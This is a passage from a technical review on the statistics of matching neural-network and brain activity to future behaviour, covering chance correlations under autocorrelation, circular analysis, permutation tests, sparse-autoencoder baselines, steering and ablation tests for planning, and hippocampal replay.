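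Neighbouring steps of a run are seldom independent, however. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the autocorrelations of the component and the target, meaning the correlation of each series with itself one step later. If these correlations fade geometrically over longer gaps, the variance of a chance correlation grows by the factor

1 + 2[ρ₁ρ₂ + (ρ₁ρ₂)² + …] = (1 + ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 − ρ₁ρ₂)

Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size:

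n_eff = n (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

If both autocorrelations are 0.95, 1,000 steps are worth only about 51 independent samples. The standard deviation of z rises to 0.144, and the best z to 0.68, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.59. The same calculation gives the best chance correlation for other sizes of search:

| Unrelated pairs searched | 1,000 independent samples | 1,000 steps, both autocorrelations 0.95 |
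|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 1 billion | 0.19 | 0.70 |

Autocorrelation therefore raises the risk of a false match more than the size of the search does. It matters only when both series are autocorrelated, since n_eff equals n if either ρ is zero. But plans and positions both persist over time, and methods such as DCA and slow feature analysis favour persistent components. When both autocorrelations are 0.99, only about ten effective samples remain.

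The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and the values roughly normal. Components usually overlap, so the search covers fewer independent pairs than it appears to, which lowers the best score expected by chance. Rare on/off features raise it. Suppose each feature is active on two of 1,000 steps and each event follows ten of the 1,000. In about 90 of a million unrelated pairs, both activations will precede the event by chance, giving a correlation of 0.45.

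The number of pairs that a paper mentions often understates the search, because other choices multiply it:

- Lags: a researcher who tries ten lags scores every pair ten times.
- Layers: a dictionary for each layer provides a new set of components.
- Thresholds: each cut-off for counting a feature as on gives every pair another score.
- Dictionary seeds: SAEs trained from different random starting points learn partly different features, so retraining gives the search another chance.
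- Discarded runs: each rule for excluding odd-looking runs is another version of the analysis if the researcher chooses it after seeing the scores.

Comparing a million pairs across ten lags, five layers, five thresholds and four seeds gives a billion comparisons, although many of these would be near-duplicates. Researchers may not know how much they have searched. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes them alternating between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

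### Choosing and scoring on the same data

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* how badly selection can distort a decoding result. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two judgement tasks. Using all the scans, they first selected the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in which any two conditions differed at p < 0.001. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the task and the object category with more than 90% accuracy. They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

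The data were split into odd and even runs too late, because the test runs had already been used to select the voxels. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object category fell only to about 75% and remained significant.

A survey of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 found at least one analysis with this kind of flaw in 57 of them. It did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on it. Other researchers disputed which practices the criticism applied to and how much harm they did, but largely agreed on the mechanism.

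Choosing components on some episodes and scoring them on others corrects for the search. It also makes real effects easier to detect. If the scoring episodes contain 1,000 steps with autocorrelations of 0.95, a single pair chosen beforehand needs a correlation of about 0.23 to be significant at the 5% level. The best of a million pairs tested on those steps would need about 0.65.

Splitting the data has limits. If a researcher uses the scoring episodes to revise the analysis, those episodes no longer provide an independent test of the revised version. Steps within an episode are still autocorrelated, so the test must allow for that. If the treasure is nearly always on the left in one level of a game, a component that identifies the level will predict the turn in both halves of the data.

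### Testing the whole search at once

A maximum-statistic permutation test measures how good the best match would be if nothing were related. It takes four steps:

1. Break the link between activity and outcomes, for example by giving each run the outcome of another run.
2. Repeat the entire search and record only its highest score.
3. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Accept a real match only if its score exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

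If nothing is related, this procedure has about a 5% chance of accepting at least one match. The researcher doesn't have to estimate how many pairs are independent, because reassigning outcomes preserves the overlap between components. But the repeated search has to include every choice that could have raised the real score. If the researcher tried ten lags on the real data but only one in the permutations, the threshold will be too low.

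Rare features cause a problem here too, because chance correlations of 0.45 from features that were active only twice would set the threshold for every other feature. Converting each score to a p-value (the probability of a score at least that high by chance) before taking the maximum puts rare and common features on the same scale.

A match can pass this test and still have an inflated score. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, using a corrected threshold based on the largest cluster in each of 1,000 simulations with no effect. The selected region appeared to respond significantly more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations, although only five were expected at the 5% level. Noise that happened to favour A had helped some voxels pass the threshold. An unbiased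 estimate of a match's strength therefore still requires fresh episodes.

### When activity and behaviour both change slowly

A permutation test that shuffles individual steps destroys the autocorrelation. In the example with a million pairs, it would put the highest correlation arising by chance at about 0.15, when the true figure is 0.59.

Treating related observations as independent is a common mistake. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In the T-maze, 20 runs of 50 steps contain 1,000 activity vectors but only 20 turns, so a test for the turn has 20 independent samples.

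Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that a similar mistake undermined a well-known finding about the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards. Several groups had reported striatal "action-value neurons", whose firing follows the reward an animal expects from one action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, then paired them with action values from unrelated simulated learners. The standard regression classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It detected the same percentage of simulated neurons that did encode action values.

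Real neurons from unrelated experiments produced similar errors. When paired with simulated action values, 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex passed the test, as did 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Doubling the number of trial blocks didn't help. For a random walk, more trials can even increase the share of false positives, because fewer results count as noise under the test while the drift continues.

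Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing how well each neuron's activity matches the action values from its own session with how well it matches those from other sessions. Activity and action values from different sessions still change slowly, but have no real connection to each other. The test classified about 10% of the drifting neurons as action-value neurons, the chance rate, but it also detected fewer of the real ones (29%). In recordings of 214 neurons from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, it reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

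Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) defended the criticised findings in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. They accepted that slow changes can inflate such results, and cited simulations by Harris in which standard regression produced "nonsense correlations" between behaviour and autocorrelated activity. But when they reanalysed their own recordings from eight areas of the rat brain with stricter tests, they still found most of the signals.

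One of these tests swapped sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done. Another, which Shin and colleagues took from Harris, replaced the real behaviour with simulated "pseudosessions" that had the same sequence of reward conditions. Two more randomised the neural activity by breaking it into waves of different frequencies and shifting each wave's timing at random without changing its strength. In the pseudosession and wave-based tests, action-value signals were significant in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Swapping sessions gave somewhat lower figures, but they were still significant in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

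Shin and colleagues think that swapping sessions can be too strict a test. In their task, the better side changed at the start of every block, and blocks had similar lengths in every session. Action values from different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together, or in opposite directions, so a neuron that really encoded action values would also match those from the wrong sessions. This objection is reasonable and also applies to artificial agents. If every T-maze run follows the same timetable, a component for position will predict future position equally well after the researcher swaps runs. The researcher would then reject a real match, although a component that only tracked time could have produced the same match.

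The two groups disagree about a simpler correction, which adds the neuron's activity on previous trials to the regression. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that it still left too many false positives. In Shin and colleagues' simulations, it reduced them to the chance rate, but the random fluctuations in firing rate faded to about 1% of their size within 20 trials. Slower drift would be harder to correct. The wave-based tests are more persuasive because they preserve the real neurons' slow fluctuations.

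The original percentages were probably too high, but Shin and colleagues' results suggest that some action-value signal remains. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) also supports this view. It reports that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons in mice.

A researcher with only one long recording can't swap sessions but can use *circular shifts*, which slide the behaviour along the activity by a random number of steps and move whatever runs off the end back to the beginning. This preserves almost all of the autocorrelation but gives few independent comparisons. With an autocorrelation of 0.95, a series takes about 58 steps to become nearly unrelated to its earlier values, so 1,000 steps allow only about 17 well-separated shifts, which is too few for a convincing p-value. Regular tasks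 create another problem, because shifting runs of 52 steps by exactly 52 steps lines each run up with the next.

Changing the experiment can be better than correcting the statistics. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also simulated a task that mixed the reward conditions at random from trial to trial. When they tested late trials against the reward probabilities themselves, they identified 59% of the real action-value neurons and wrongly identified 8.5% of the drifting ones. An experimenter can easily do the same with an artificial agent by choosing the treasure's side at random before each run.

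None of these methods shows which of several related variables a component represents. In another simulation, 38% of neurons that encoded only the probability of choosing an action passed the standard test for action value.

### Long lists of matches and tests on clusters

A researcher who wants a catalogue of components, and not just the best one, may accept some errors. False-discovery control limits the expected share of false matches on the list. In the usual method, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

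pₖ ≤ qk / m

The first k matches go on the list. If a search over a million pairs puts 2,000 matches on the list at q = 0.05, about 100 of them may be false. The method doesn't identify which ones. If the researcher picks the strongest match from the list, its score will still be inflated.

False-discovery control also relies on correct p-values. Suppose the researcher in the example with autocorrelations of 0.95 calculates p-values as if all 1,000 steps were independent. About 21% of a million unrelated pairs would then have a p-value below 0.0001, and the procedure would accept them along with the real matches.

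Tests on clusters can be circular even when they don't use the outcome. Suppose a researcher divides 100 moments into two clusters by their activity, then tests whether the clusters differ in activity. Even if all the moments come from a single normal distribution, cutting it in the middle puts the two averages 1.6 standard deviations apart. An ordinary t-test then gives a value of about 13, when anything above 2 is normally significant. Finding the clusters in one part of the data and testing them in another doesn't help, because assigning the new moments to the nearest cluster divides them by activity again. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a related example, in which researchers group neurons by their initial activity and then find that the groups respond differently to a manipulation.

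*Selective inference* corrects for this by comparing the result only with random datasets that the method would have clustered in the same way. Existing versions typically cover specific clustering algorithms and assume normally distributed noise. They also don't account for the researcher choosing the number of clusters by eye. Testing whether the clusters precede different turns doesn't require this correction, as long as the turns didn't influence the clustering.

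### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

A match may replicate on new runs even though training the dictionary contributed nothing to it. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will happen to separate left-turn runs from right-turn runs. Data splitting and permutation tests won't detect this problem, because the correlation is real. To find out whether training mattered, the researcher has to repeat the search with a random dictionary and compare the results.

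Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made this comparison on the language model Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features and others in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. One test resembled post-hoc matching. For each concept, such as the sentiment of a text, they picked the feature that best separated positive from negative examples and used it to classify texts. At one sparsity level, ordinary SAEs and SAEs whose decoder directions were fixed at random both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. They conclude that a dictionary's size alone can inflate such scores.

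Random directions did worse on other tests. In one comparison, fixing the decoder reduced the variance that the SAE explained from 85% to 58% and scores for editing facts in the model from about 0.73 to 0.60. The version that came closest to ordinary SAEs overall was much less random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. That limit allows a learned part up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction, which is large compared with the cosine similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions in this model typically have. This version's strong results are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than they first appear.

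Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The best design recovered 43%. An SAE could easily miss a feature for a rare plan.

The other useful baseline is an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature with Paulo and colleagues' test of how well its name predicts where it is active. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

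However, features from random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve, or even strengthen, sparse patterns already present in text. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn anything from trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

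Other results are more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which naming scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more about the board from trained game-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' explanation is that useful concepts in a board game, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be as rare as many concepts in text. If they are right, untrained networks may be a more informative baseline for games and agents than for language.

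For the T-maze, the researcher could feed the trained agent's recorded observations to a network with random weights and repeat the search on that network's activity. A recurrent network may retain some trace of the cue without any training. If the random network's components predict the trained agent's turn equally well, the original match provides no evidence that the agent learned to represent the turn, though the match isn't necessarily due to chance.

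Similar controls exist for other methods. Maboudi and colleagues scrambled the transition matrix of a hidden Markov model, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, steered with random features and directions. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, recommends testing every proposed discovery against a benchmark model that incorporates what is already known. He estimates that presenting existing knowledge as new discovery has affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade.

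### What to report

A paper that claims a match between a component and a future event should give:

- the number of components, targets, lags, layers, thresholds and seeds that the researchers tried, including any they dropped
- the rule for excluding runs, and whether they chose it before seeing any scores
- which episodes they used to choose components and which to score them, and how many times they used the scoring episodes
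- the number of independent episodes, and the autocorrelation of both the component and the target
- how they broke the link between activity and outcome, and which slow changes or repeated schedules this preserved
- the best score from each repeated search, or at least the 95th percentile of those scores
- the chosen component's score on the selection episodes and on fresh ones, with a margin of error
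- for a list of matches, its length and the expected number of false entries
- the results of the same search on a random dictionary and on an untrained network
- how often a similar component appeared when they retrained the dictionary from another seed

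## Telling anticipation apart from a description of the present

A component can pass every statistical test that rules out a chance match with future states and still encode only the present. In most board games, each move changes only a few squares, so a component that describes the current board also matches the next one, on new episodes and often at several lags.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) give two explanations for activity that predicts later words in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help later, even though it is irrelevant to the current output. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the features that help most now happen to help later as well. Post-hoc matching alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

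### Information beyond the present state

Conditional mutual information measures how much a component C reveals about a future F to somebody who already knows the present state S:

I(C; F | S) = H(F | S) − H(F | S, C)

The first term is the uncertainty about the future given the present, and the second is what remains after also learning the component's value.

Suppose a path with two lanes leads to a fork. The agent turns left 80% of the time from the left lane and right 80% of the time from the right lane. A researcher records 200 runs and notes which of three components are active just before the fork.

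| Lane | Turn | Runs | Lane component active | Plan component active | Crossing component active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 80 | 80 | 72 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Right | Left | 20 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Right | Right | 80 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The lane component encodes only where the agent is. The plan component is active before 90% of left turns and 10% of right turns, whichever lane the agent is in. The crossing component is active when the agent is about to cross to the other side. Their scores, in bits, are:

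| Component | Information about the turn | Same, minus the lane's own information | Information about the turn, given the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Crossing | 0 | −0.28 | 0.72 |

The lane component no longer looks useful once the researcher takes the lane into account. The crossing component determines the turn when combined with the lane, though it looks useless by itself.

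The simplest way to use a present-state baseline is to score the component and the present separately and subtract. The weakness of this method, shown in the middle column, is that a component that encodes only what the baseline lacks can get a negative score. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to the baselines that language researchers use. It is better to compare a predictor that receives the present alone with one that receives both the present and the component.

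Estimating the last column requires many runs from each present state, but most positions in a long game occur only once. Each of these has only one recorded future, so the estimated uncertainty is zero and no component can reduce it. If positions occur two or three times, chance matches inflate the estimate.

One solution is to compress the states first. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) converted blocks of a language model's activity into a limited set of codes, without labels, and counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. The code for the latest 16 positions shared a lot of information with the final-layer activity that determined the next token. After conditioning on the last of those positions, the other 15 added much less, about 0.3 on a scale where 1 was the highest score in the analysis, so most of what the earlier positions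 seemed to contribute was already available at the last one.

Compression is also risky because a component can appear to anticipate the future when it only encodes something about the present that the description leaves out, such as the heading of the mice in Krumin and colleagues' study.

### When the present fixes the future

In Sokoban the whole board is visible and the rules involve no chance. If an agent always takes the same action in the same position, the current board determines every later action and board until the level ends. H(F | S) is therefore zero, so given the current board, no component provides any additional information about the future. This holds even for an agent that compares dozens of routes before each move.

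A predictable environment doesn't guarantee this result. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) calls an agent's interface with its environment fully observable if the next observation depends only on the current observation and action. An agent with a memory can have such an interface and still act differently on identical boards, depending on how it reached them. Its activity may then carry information about the future that the current board doesn't.

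Randomness doesn't necessarily make conditional information useful either. A language model usually picks its words by sampling, so the text so far doesn't determine the continuation. But anyone who knew the text and the model's weights could calculate every component of the model's activity, apart from small numerical differences, and would learn nothing from being told a component's value. Conditional information is therefore useful only if S leaves out something that the network has, such as earlier observations or a random choice stored in its memory.

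Processing an input can't add information about a target, a result known as the data processing inequality. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* applies it to the layers of a network, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that a language model's representation of a sentence contains the same information about any task as the sentence. The representation is still far more useful in practice. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption, since an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but only for a reader with unlimited ability to decipher it.

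### How easily a decoder can read the future

When the input already determines the future, the useful question is how *accessible* the network has made it. Hewitt and colleagues measure this by limiting the decoder to a chosen family V, such as linear models:

I_V(C → F | B) = H_V(F | B) − H_V(F | B, C)

Here B is the baseline, either the raw input or an earlier layer, and H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any decoder in the family can achieve. In practice the researcher trains two decoders of the same kind, one on B and C and the other on B with zeros in place of C. This training requires labels, but the researcher uses them only to check components found without labels.

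Suppose that two lamps, each on or off at random, are visible throughout the T-maze, and the agent has to turn left if they match. With each lamp coded as +1 or −1, the turn depends on their product. A linear decoder gets no information about the turn from the lamps alone, but it gains one bit if it also receives a component that encodes the product. The conditional mutual information given the lamps is zero in both cases, although the network has done something useful by computing the product.

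This test measures the agent's computation but not what the computation is for. "The lamps match" describes the present, and the agent may compute it before deciding which way to turn.

The baseline also needs access to comparable information. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares linear probes on a Sokoban agent's activity with linear probes on the raw board. For each square, the probes predicted how the agent would later enter it or push a box off it. The activity probes did far better, but a probe that reads one square of the raw board receives only seven numbers about that square, while the activity at the same square can include information from elsewhere on the board. Widening the probes' input to a 3 × 3 patch helped the raw-board probes much more than the activity probes. A linear decoder that receives the whole board, or an untrained network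 with the same connections, would be a stricter baseline.

Wu and colleagues designed a task that avoids this problem. At each step, a small transformer receives a random number, x. It usually has to repeat x, but sometimes it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten inputs. The current input's sin(10x) is useless for the current output, and its correlation with x is below 10⁻²⁰, so a linear decoder can't calculate it from the input. A linear decoder could read it from the activity after the first layer, so the network had computed it ahead of time.

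They then trained "myopic" networks, in which errors at later steps couldn't adjust what the network computed at earlier ones. The normalised error rose from 0.003–0.096 to 0.97–1.26, about as bad as always answering zero. This is clear evidence that the ordinary network prepares for later steps. But it does so by computing a fact about its present input, not a representation of a later state.

Wu and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, breadcrumbs explained the behaviour of small language models fairly well, while pre-caching was more important in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear where it has no use. A component that is irrelevant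 to the current output may therefore result from this sharing rather than from preparation for a later output.

### Experiments that separate a plan from the present

The most direct design is to compare moments that have the same present but different futures. Suppose a researcher has 40 pairs of moments matched for position, heading and speed, and in each pair one moment is followed by a left turn and the other by a right turn. If a component chosen beforehand is unrelated to the turn, it should be higher before the left turn in about 20 pairs, and in 30 or more only about 0.1% of the time.

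Matching also improves the permutation test for large searches. Exchanging outcomes only within matched pairs preserves the link between the present and the future, whereas exchanging them between arbitrary runs breaks it, so a component that describes the present can pass the test.

The reverse comparison is between different places and situations that lead to the same left turn. A component that represents the coming turn should be active across them, so the comparison rules out a component that represents only one particular stretch of corridor.

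Matched moments can still differ in the agent's memory of the cue. An experimenter could separate that memory from a plan for the turn by adding a signal halfway along the T-maze corridor in a random half of the runs. The signal would mean that the agent should turn away from the cue, so the cue alone would no longer predict the correct turn. When the signal appears, a plan should reverse, while a memory of the cue should stay the same. The signal also provides a check on the analysis, because no component can predict beforehand whether it will appear. A component that seems to do so must contain information from later activity, perhaps through smoothing.

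In a fully visible game, an experimenter can test for anticipation by adding a wall that blocks the agent's route ten moves ahead but leaves its surroundings and its best next move unchanged. A component that represents the plan should change immediately, but so would one that merely detects the wall, so the experiment also needs a comparison with a wall of the same size that blocks nothing. Blocking the route in several different ways also helps, because a plan component should respond similarly to all of them. The Sokoban study includes examples of walls appearing and disappearing, in which the decoded plan adapted. These examples are encouraging, but they are not a controlled comparison of this kind.

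Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used a related contrast. They trained small language models to find routes through graphs, each with two correct routes and a decoy that shared no nodes with either. They then measured how much information the activity before the answer carried about the correct route that the model *didn't* take. In ordinary models, the activity carried about 7.6 times as much information about the unused route as about the decoy on short routes, and about 1.45 times as much on long routes. If the activity only encoded a copy of the graph, it should not favour the unused route over the decoy. However, the models may have encoded the route as valid without evaluating whether to take it, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

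Another test is to give the agent more time to compute while the board stays the same. The Sokoban agent performs three rounds of internal computation per move. In each of 1,000 episodes, the researchers made it stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those rounds. They would not have improved if the agent's activity had held only a finished description of the board, so the agent was still computing something.

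The network could in principle have been computing a better description of the current board. One can test this by decoding a property of that board, such as the distance from each box to the nearest wall, over the same 15 rounds. If the accuracy of this decoding levels off early while predictions of later moves keep improving, planning becomes the more likely explanation.

### What steering and ablation add

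All these designs compare activity with behaviour. Steering and ablation change the activity. If w is a component's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activity, the two basic operations are

steering: h′ = h + αw

ablation: h′ = h − (h · w)w

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and ablation removes the part of the activity that lies along w. If behaviour changes more than it does under suitable controls, the rest of the network uses that direction. This rules out a component that only correlates with the future, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents.

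If the researcher adds a direction to the network's activity at a single step in the T-maze corridor and the agent later turns left, the direction could be any of at least three kinds. Putting a side door in the corridor and giving the reversal signal before the steering would help distinguish them.

| What the direction stands for | At a side door on the left | At the fork | At the fork, after a reversal signal |
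|---|---|---|---|
| A tendency to move left | Goes through it | Turns left, if the effect lasts | Turns left, if the effect lasts |
| A memory of a left cue | Walks past | Turns left | Turns right |
| A plan to turn left at the fork | Walks past | Turns left | Turns left |

It is better to steer briefly and then stop. Steering at every step would keep the tendency present at the fork, making it much harder to tell from the plan.

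Ablation allows a similar comparison. Rofin and colleagues removed sparse features from the language model Gemma 2 2B at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They divided the total change at later positions by the change in the immediate prediction. A high ratio is evidence against an immediate output tendency, though a memory of the input can also produce a high ratio.

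Rofin and colleagues also trained linear decoders to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The features with the highest ratios tended to contribute less to these decoders, which they consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. This conclusion may be too strong, since a decoder trained on ordinary text will rely on whatever predicts later words on average and could miss an occasional plan. But the result is a reason for caution about post-hoc matching, because the components that best predict later tokens may not be the ones through which the network affects them.

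Researchers disagree about which effects steering a component must have for it to count as a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires that the component cause a particular later word or concept and also shape the text before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) has stricter criteria. The feature must promote the later word when its direction is passed through the model's output layer, and suppressing the feature must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word.

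These criteria can miss real plans. The T-maze agent walks forward whichever way it plans to turn, so reversing its plan should not change any step before the fork. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) allow for this by separating *forward planning*, which creates a representation of the goal, from *backward planning*, which uses that representation to choose the intermediate steps. They still look for both before they conclude that a model plans, and the agent in the corridor would show only forward planning.

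Something that isn't a plan can also meet the criteria. In one of Nainani and colleagues' programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B wrote a formula for the nth tetrahedral number that included the term n + 2. A feature that promoted "2" met all their conditions, and they found it as early as the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. That word probably came before the instructions specified which number to find. Suppressing the feature led to a different formula, perhaps because it changed how the model represented the task.

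Nainani and colleagues exclude two kinds of ambiguous case. In the first, the later word already appears in the prompt, so the feature may only reflect that earlier occurrence. In the second, steering produces nonsense, so the loss of the later word shows only that the intervention damaged the model.

### Controls for steering

Adding a large enough vector to the activity can change behaviour in almost any direction, so the researcher should repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. In the Sokoban study, random vectors scaled to a similar length made the agent take the intended longer path in about 30% of the relevant levels, but the rate varied so widely between vectors that a single one would have been a poor control. Random vectors may also be too weak a control, since many of them point where the activity hardly varies and may have little effect on later layers. Other components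 from the same dictionary provide a stricter comparison. The strength of the added vector also matters. If a plan normally takes the values +1 and −1, adding 2 turns one plan into the other, while adding 20 creates activity far outside the network's normal range.

The researcher should also steer at several positions and layers. A failure at one position doesn't show that there is no plan, because later steps may read the same information from elsewhere. Maar and colleagues suggest this is why steering at the line break in a rhyming couplet had less effect than steering at the rhyming word before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in one large model the causal influence moves from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30, so the right position can depend on the layer. However, steering at the rhyming word may change the model's representation of that word's sound rather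 than a plan for the next line.

Checking whether steering also changes the intermediate steps helps to answer that concern. If a model only stores a sound and uses it at the end of the line, steering that sound should not change the earlier words. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the final word of each steered couplet, then had the model complete what was left. If it still tends to choose a word with the target rhyme, the intermediate words must have been leading towards it. In their question-answering tests, they looked at the article before the answer, which should be "an" for "eye" and "a" for "heart". For an agent in a maze, the equivalent is to check whether the steered path is a sensible route to the new destination, including any detour it requires.

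## Replay and upcoming actions in recordings from animal brains

Much of the unsupervised work on animal brains concerns replay, the repetition of earlier firing patterns during rest or sleep. Box and colleagues report that replay in the hippocampus can run about 20 times faster than the original experience. Activity that lasted several seconds as a rat ran down a corridor may therefore recur in a fraction of a second while the rat stands still.

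A replayed path is often one that the animal could take next, but it is usually also one that the animal has taken before. Suppose a rat in a T-maze returns from the left arm, its hippocampus replays the left arm, and the rat then goes left again. The replay could be a plan for the coming run or a memory of the last one. Replay contains information about future states only if it predicts what the animal does next. To test this, a researcher could take only the runs that followed a visit to the left arm and check whether the rat goes left more often after a replay of the left arm than after a replay of the right.

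### Learning a track from the pauses

Maboudi and colleagues analysed 18 sessions in which three rats ran back and forth for water along a straight track, 150 or 200 cm long. They identified bursts, in which the combined firing of the recorded neurons rose at least three standard deviations above its mean, and kept those that occurred while the rat was nearly still. These bursts took up 1.8% of the time on average, or about 17 seconds of a 14-minute session. The standard method of detecting replay requires data from the periods of running, about 35% of the time, to determine where on the track each neuron fires.

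The 1,883 bursts averaged about 105 per session, and each burst lasted roughly eight bins of 20 ms. The researchers fitted an HMM with 30 states to each session using only these bursts. Each state tended to lead to only a few others, and each neuron was active in only a few states. One would expect this if the bursts traced paths along a track, where each place borders only a few others. Models fitted to scrambled bursts had less selective transitions.

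In one example session, the median error in locating the running rat was 5 cm, compared with 47 cm when positions were scrambled. The map from states to positions also did better than scrambled versions over the 18 sessions as a whole. The usual supervised method, which decodes position directly from the neurons' firing, was slightly more accurate. The bursts may leave out some of the spatial information in running activity, or there may be too few bursts to recover all of it.

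### What each shuffle removes

An HMM can fit new bursts well simply because certain neurons tend to fire together, even if they fire in no particular order. Maboudi and colleagues used several shuffles to find out which kind of structure their models had learned.

| Shuffle | What the researchers change | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal shuffle | Shift each neuron's spikes within a burst by a separate amount | Each neuron's own pattern over time | Firing together |
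| Time-swap | Reorder the bins within a burst, for all neurons at once | Which neurons fire together | Order within the burst |
| Pooled time-swap | Reorder the bins across all bursts | Which neurons fire together | Order, and which bins belong to the same burst |
| Poisson surrogate | Replace the spikes with random ones | Each neuron's average rate | All other structure |
| Transition shuffle | Reassign the model's probabilities of moving from each state to the others | The states, and the probability of staying in each | Which state tends to follow which |

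Models trained on real bursts fitted new real bursts better than they fitted temporally shuffled or time-swapped ones. The time-swap result shows that the models had learned more than which neurons fire together, but it doesn't show that they had learned the order of activity. Reordering the time bins also breaks up stretches in which the same neurons keep firing, so a model whose states persist but follow no preferred sequence would also fit the real bursts better.

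The transition shuffle deals with this problem by changing the model instead of the data. For each burst, the researchers calculated the likelihood under a model trained on other bursts, then under 5,000 copies of that model with shuffled transitions. A burst is *congruent* with the model if its likelihood is higher under the original than under nearly all the copies.

Suppose state 7 has a 0.60 probability of continuing, a 0.30 probability of changing to state 8, and a 0.10 probability spread evenly over the other 28 states. If a burst moves from state 7 to state 8, most shuffled copies reduce the probability of that step from 0.30 to about 0.004. If a burst stays in state 7, the probability of each step is 0.60 in every copy, so the burst won't count as congruent. The test therefore detects bursts that move through a sequence of states, but not bursts that hold one pattern.

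### How far different methods agree about replay

Maboudi and colleagues compared congruent bursts with those identified by Bayesian decoding, to see whether they were the ones other researchers would call replay. Bayesian decoding uses each neuron's firing during running to estimate a position for every bin of a burst, then checks whether the positions progress along the track more steadily than in shuffled versions of the burst. It identified 1,064 of the 1,883 bursts, or 57%, as replay.

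The researchers set the threshold for congruence so that it, like the other method, selected 57% of the bursts. The two methods then classified 60.9% of the bursts the same way. This agreement is statistically significant but modest, because two unrelated methods that each select 57% of bursts would agree on about 51% of them by chance.

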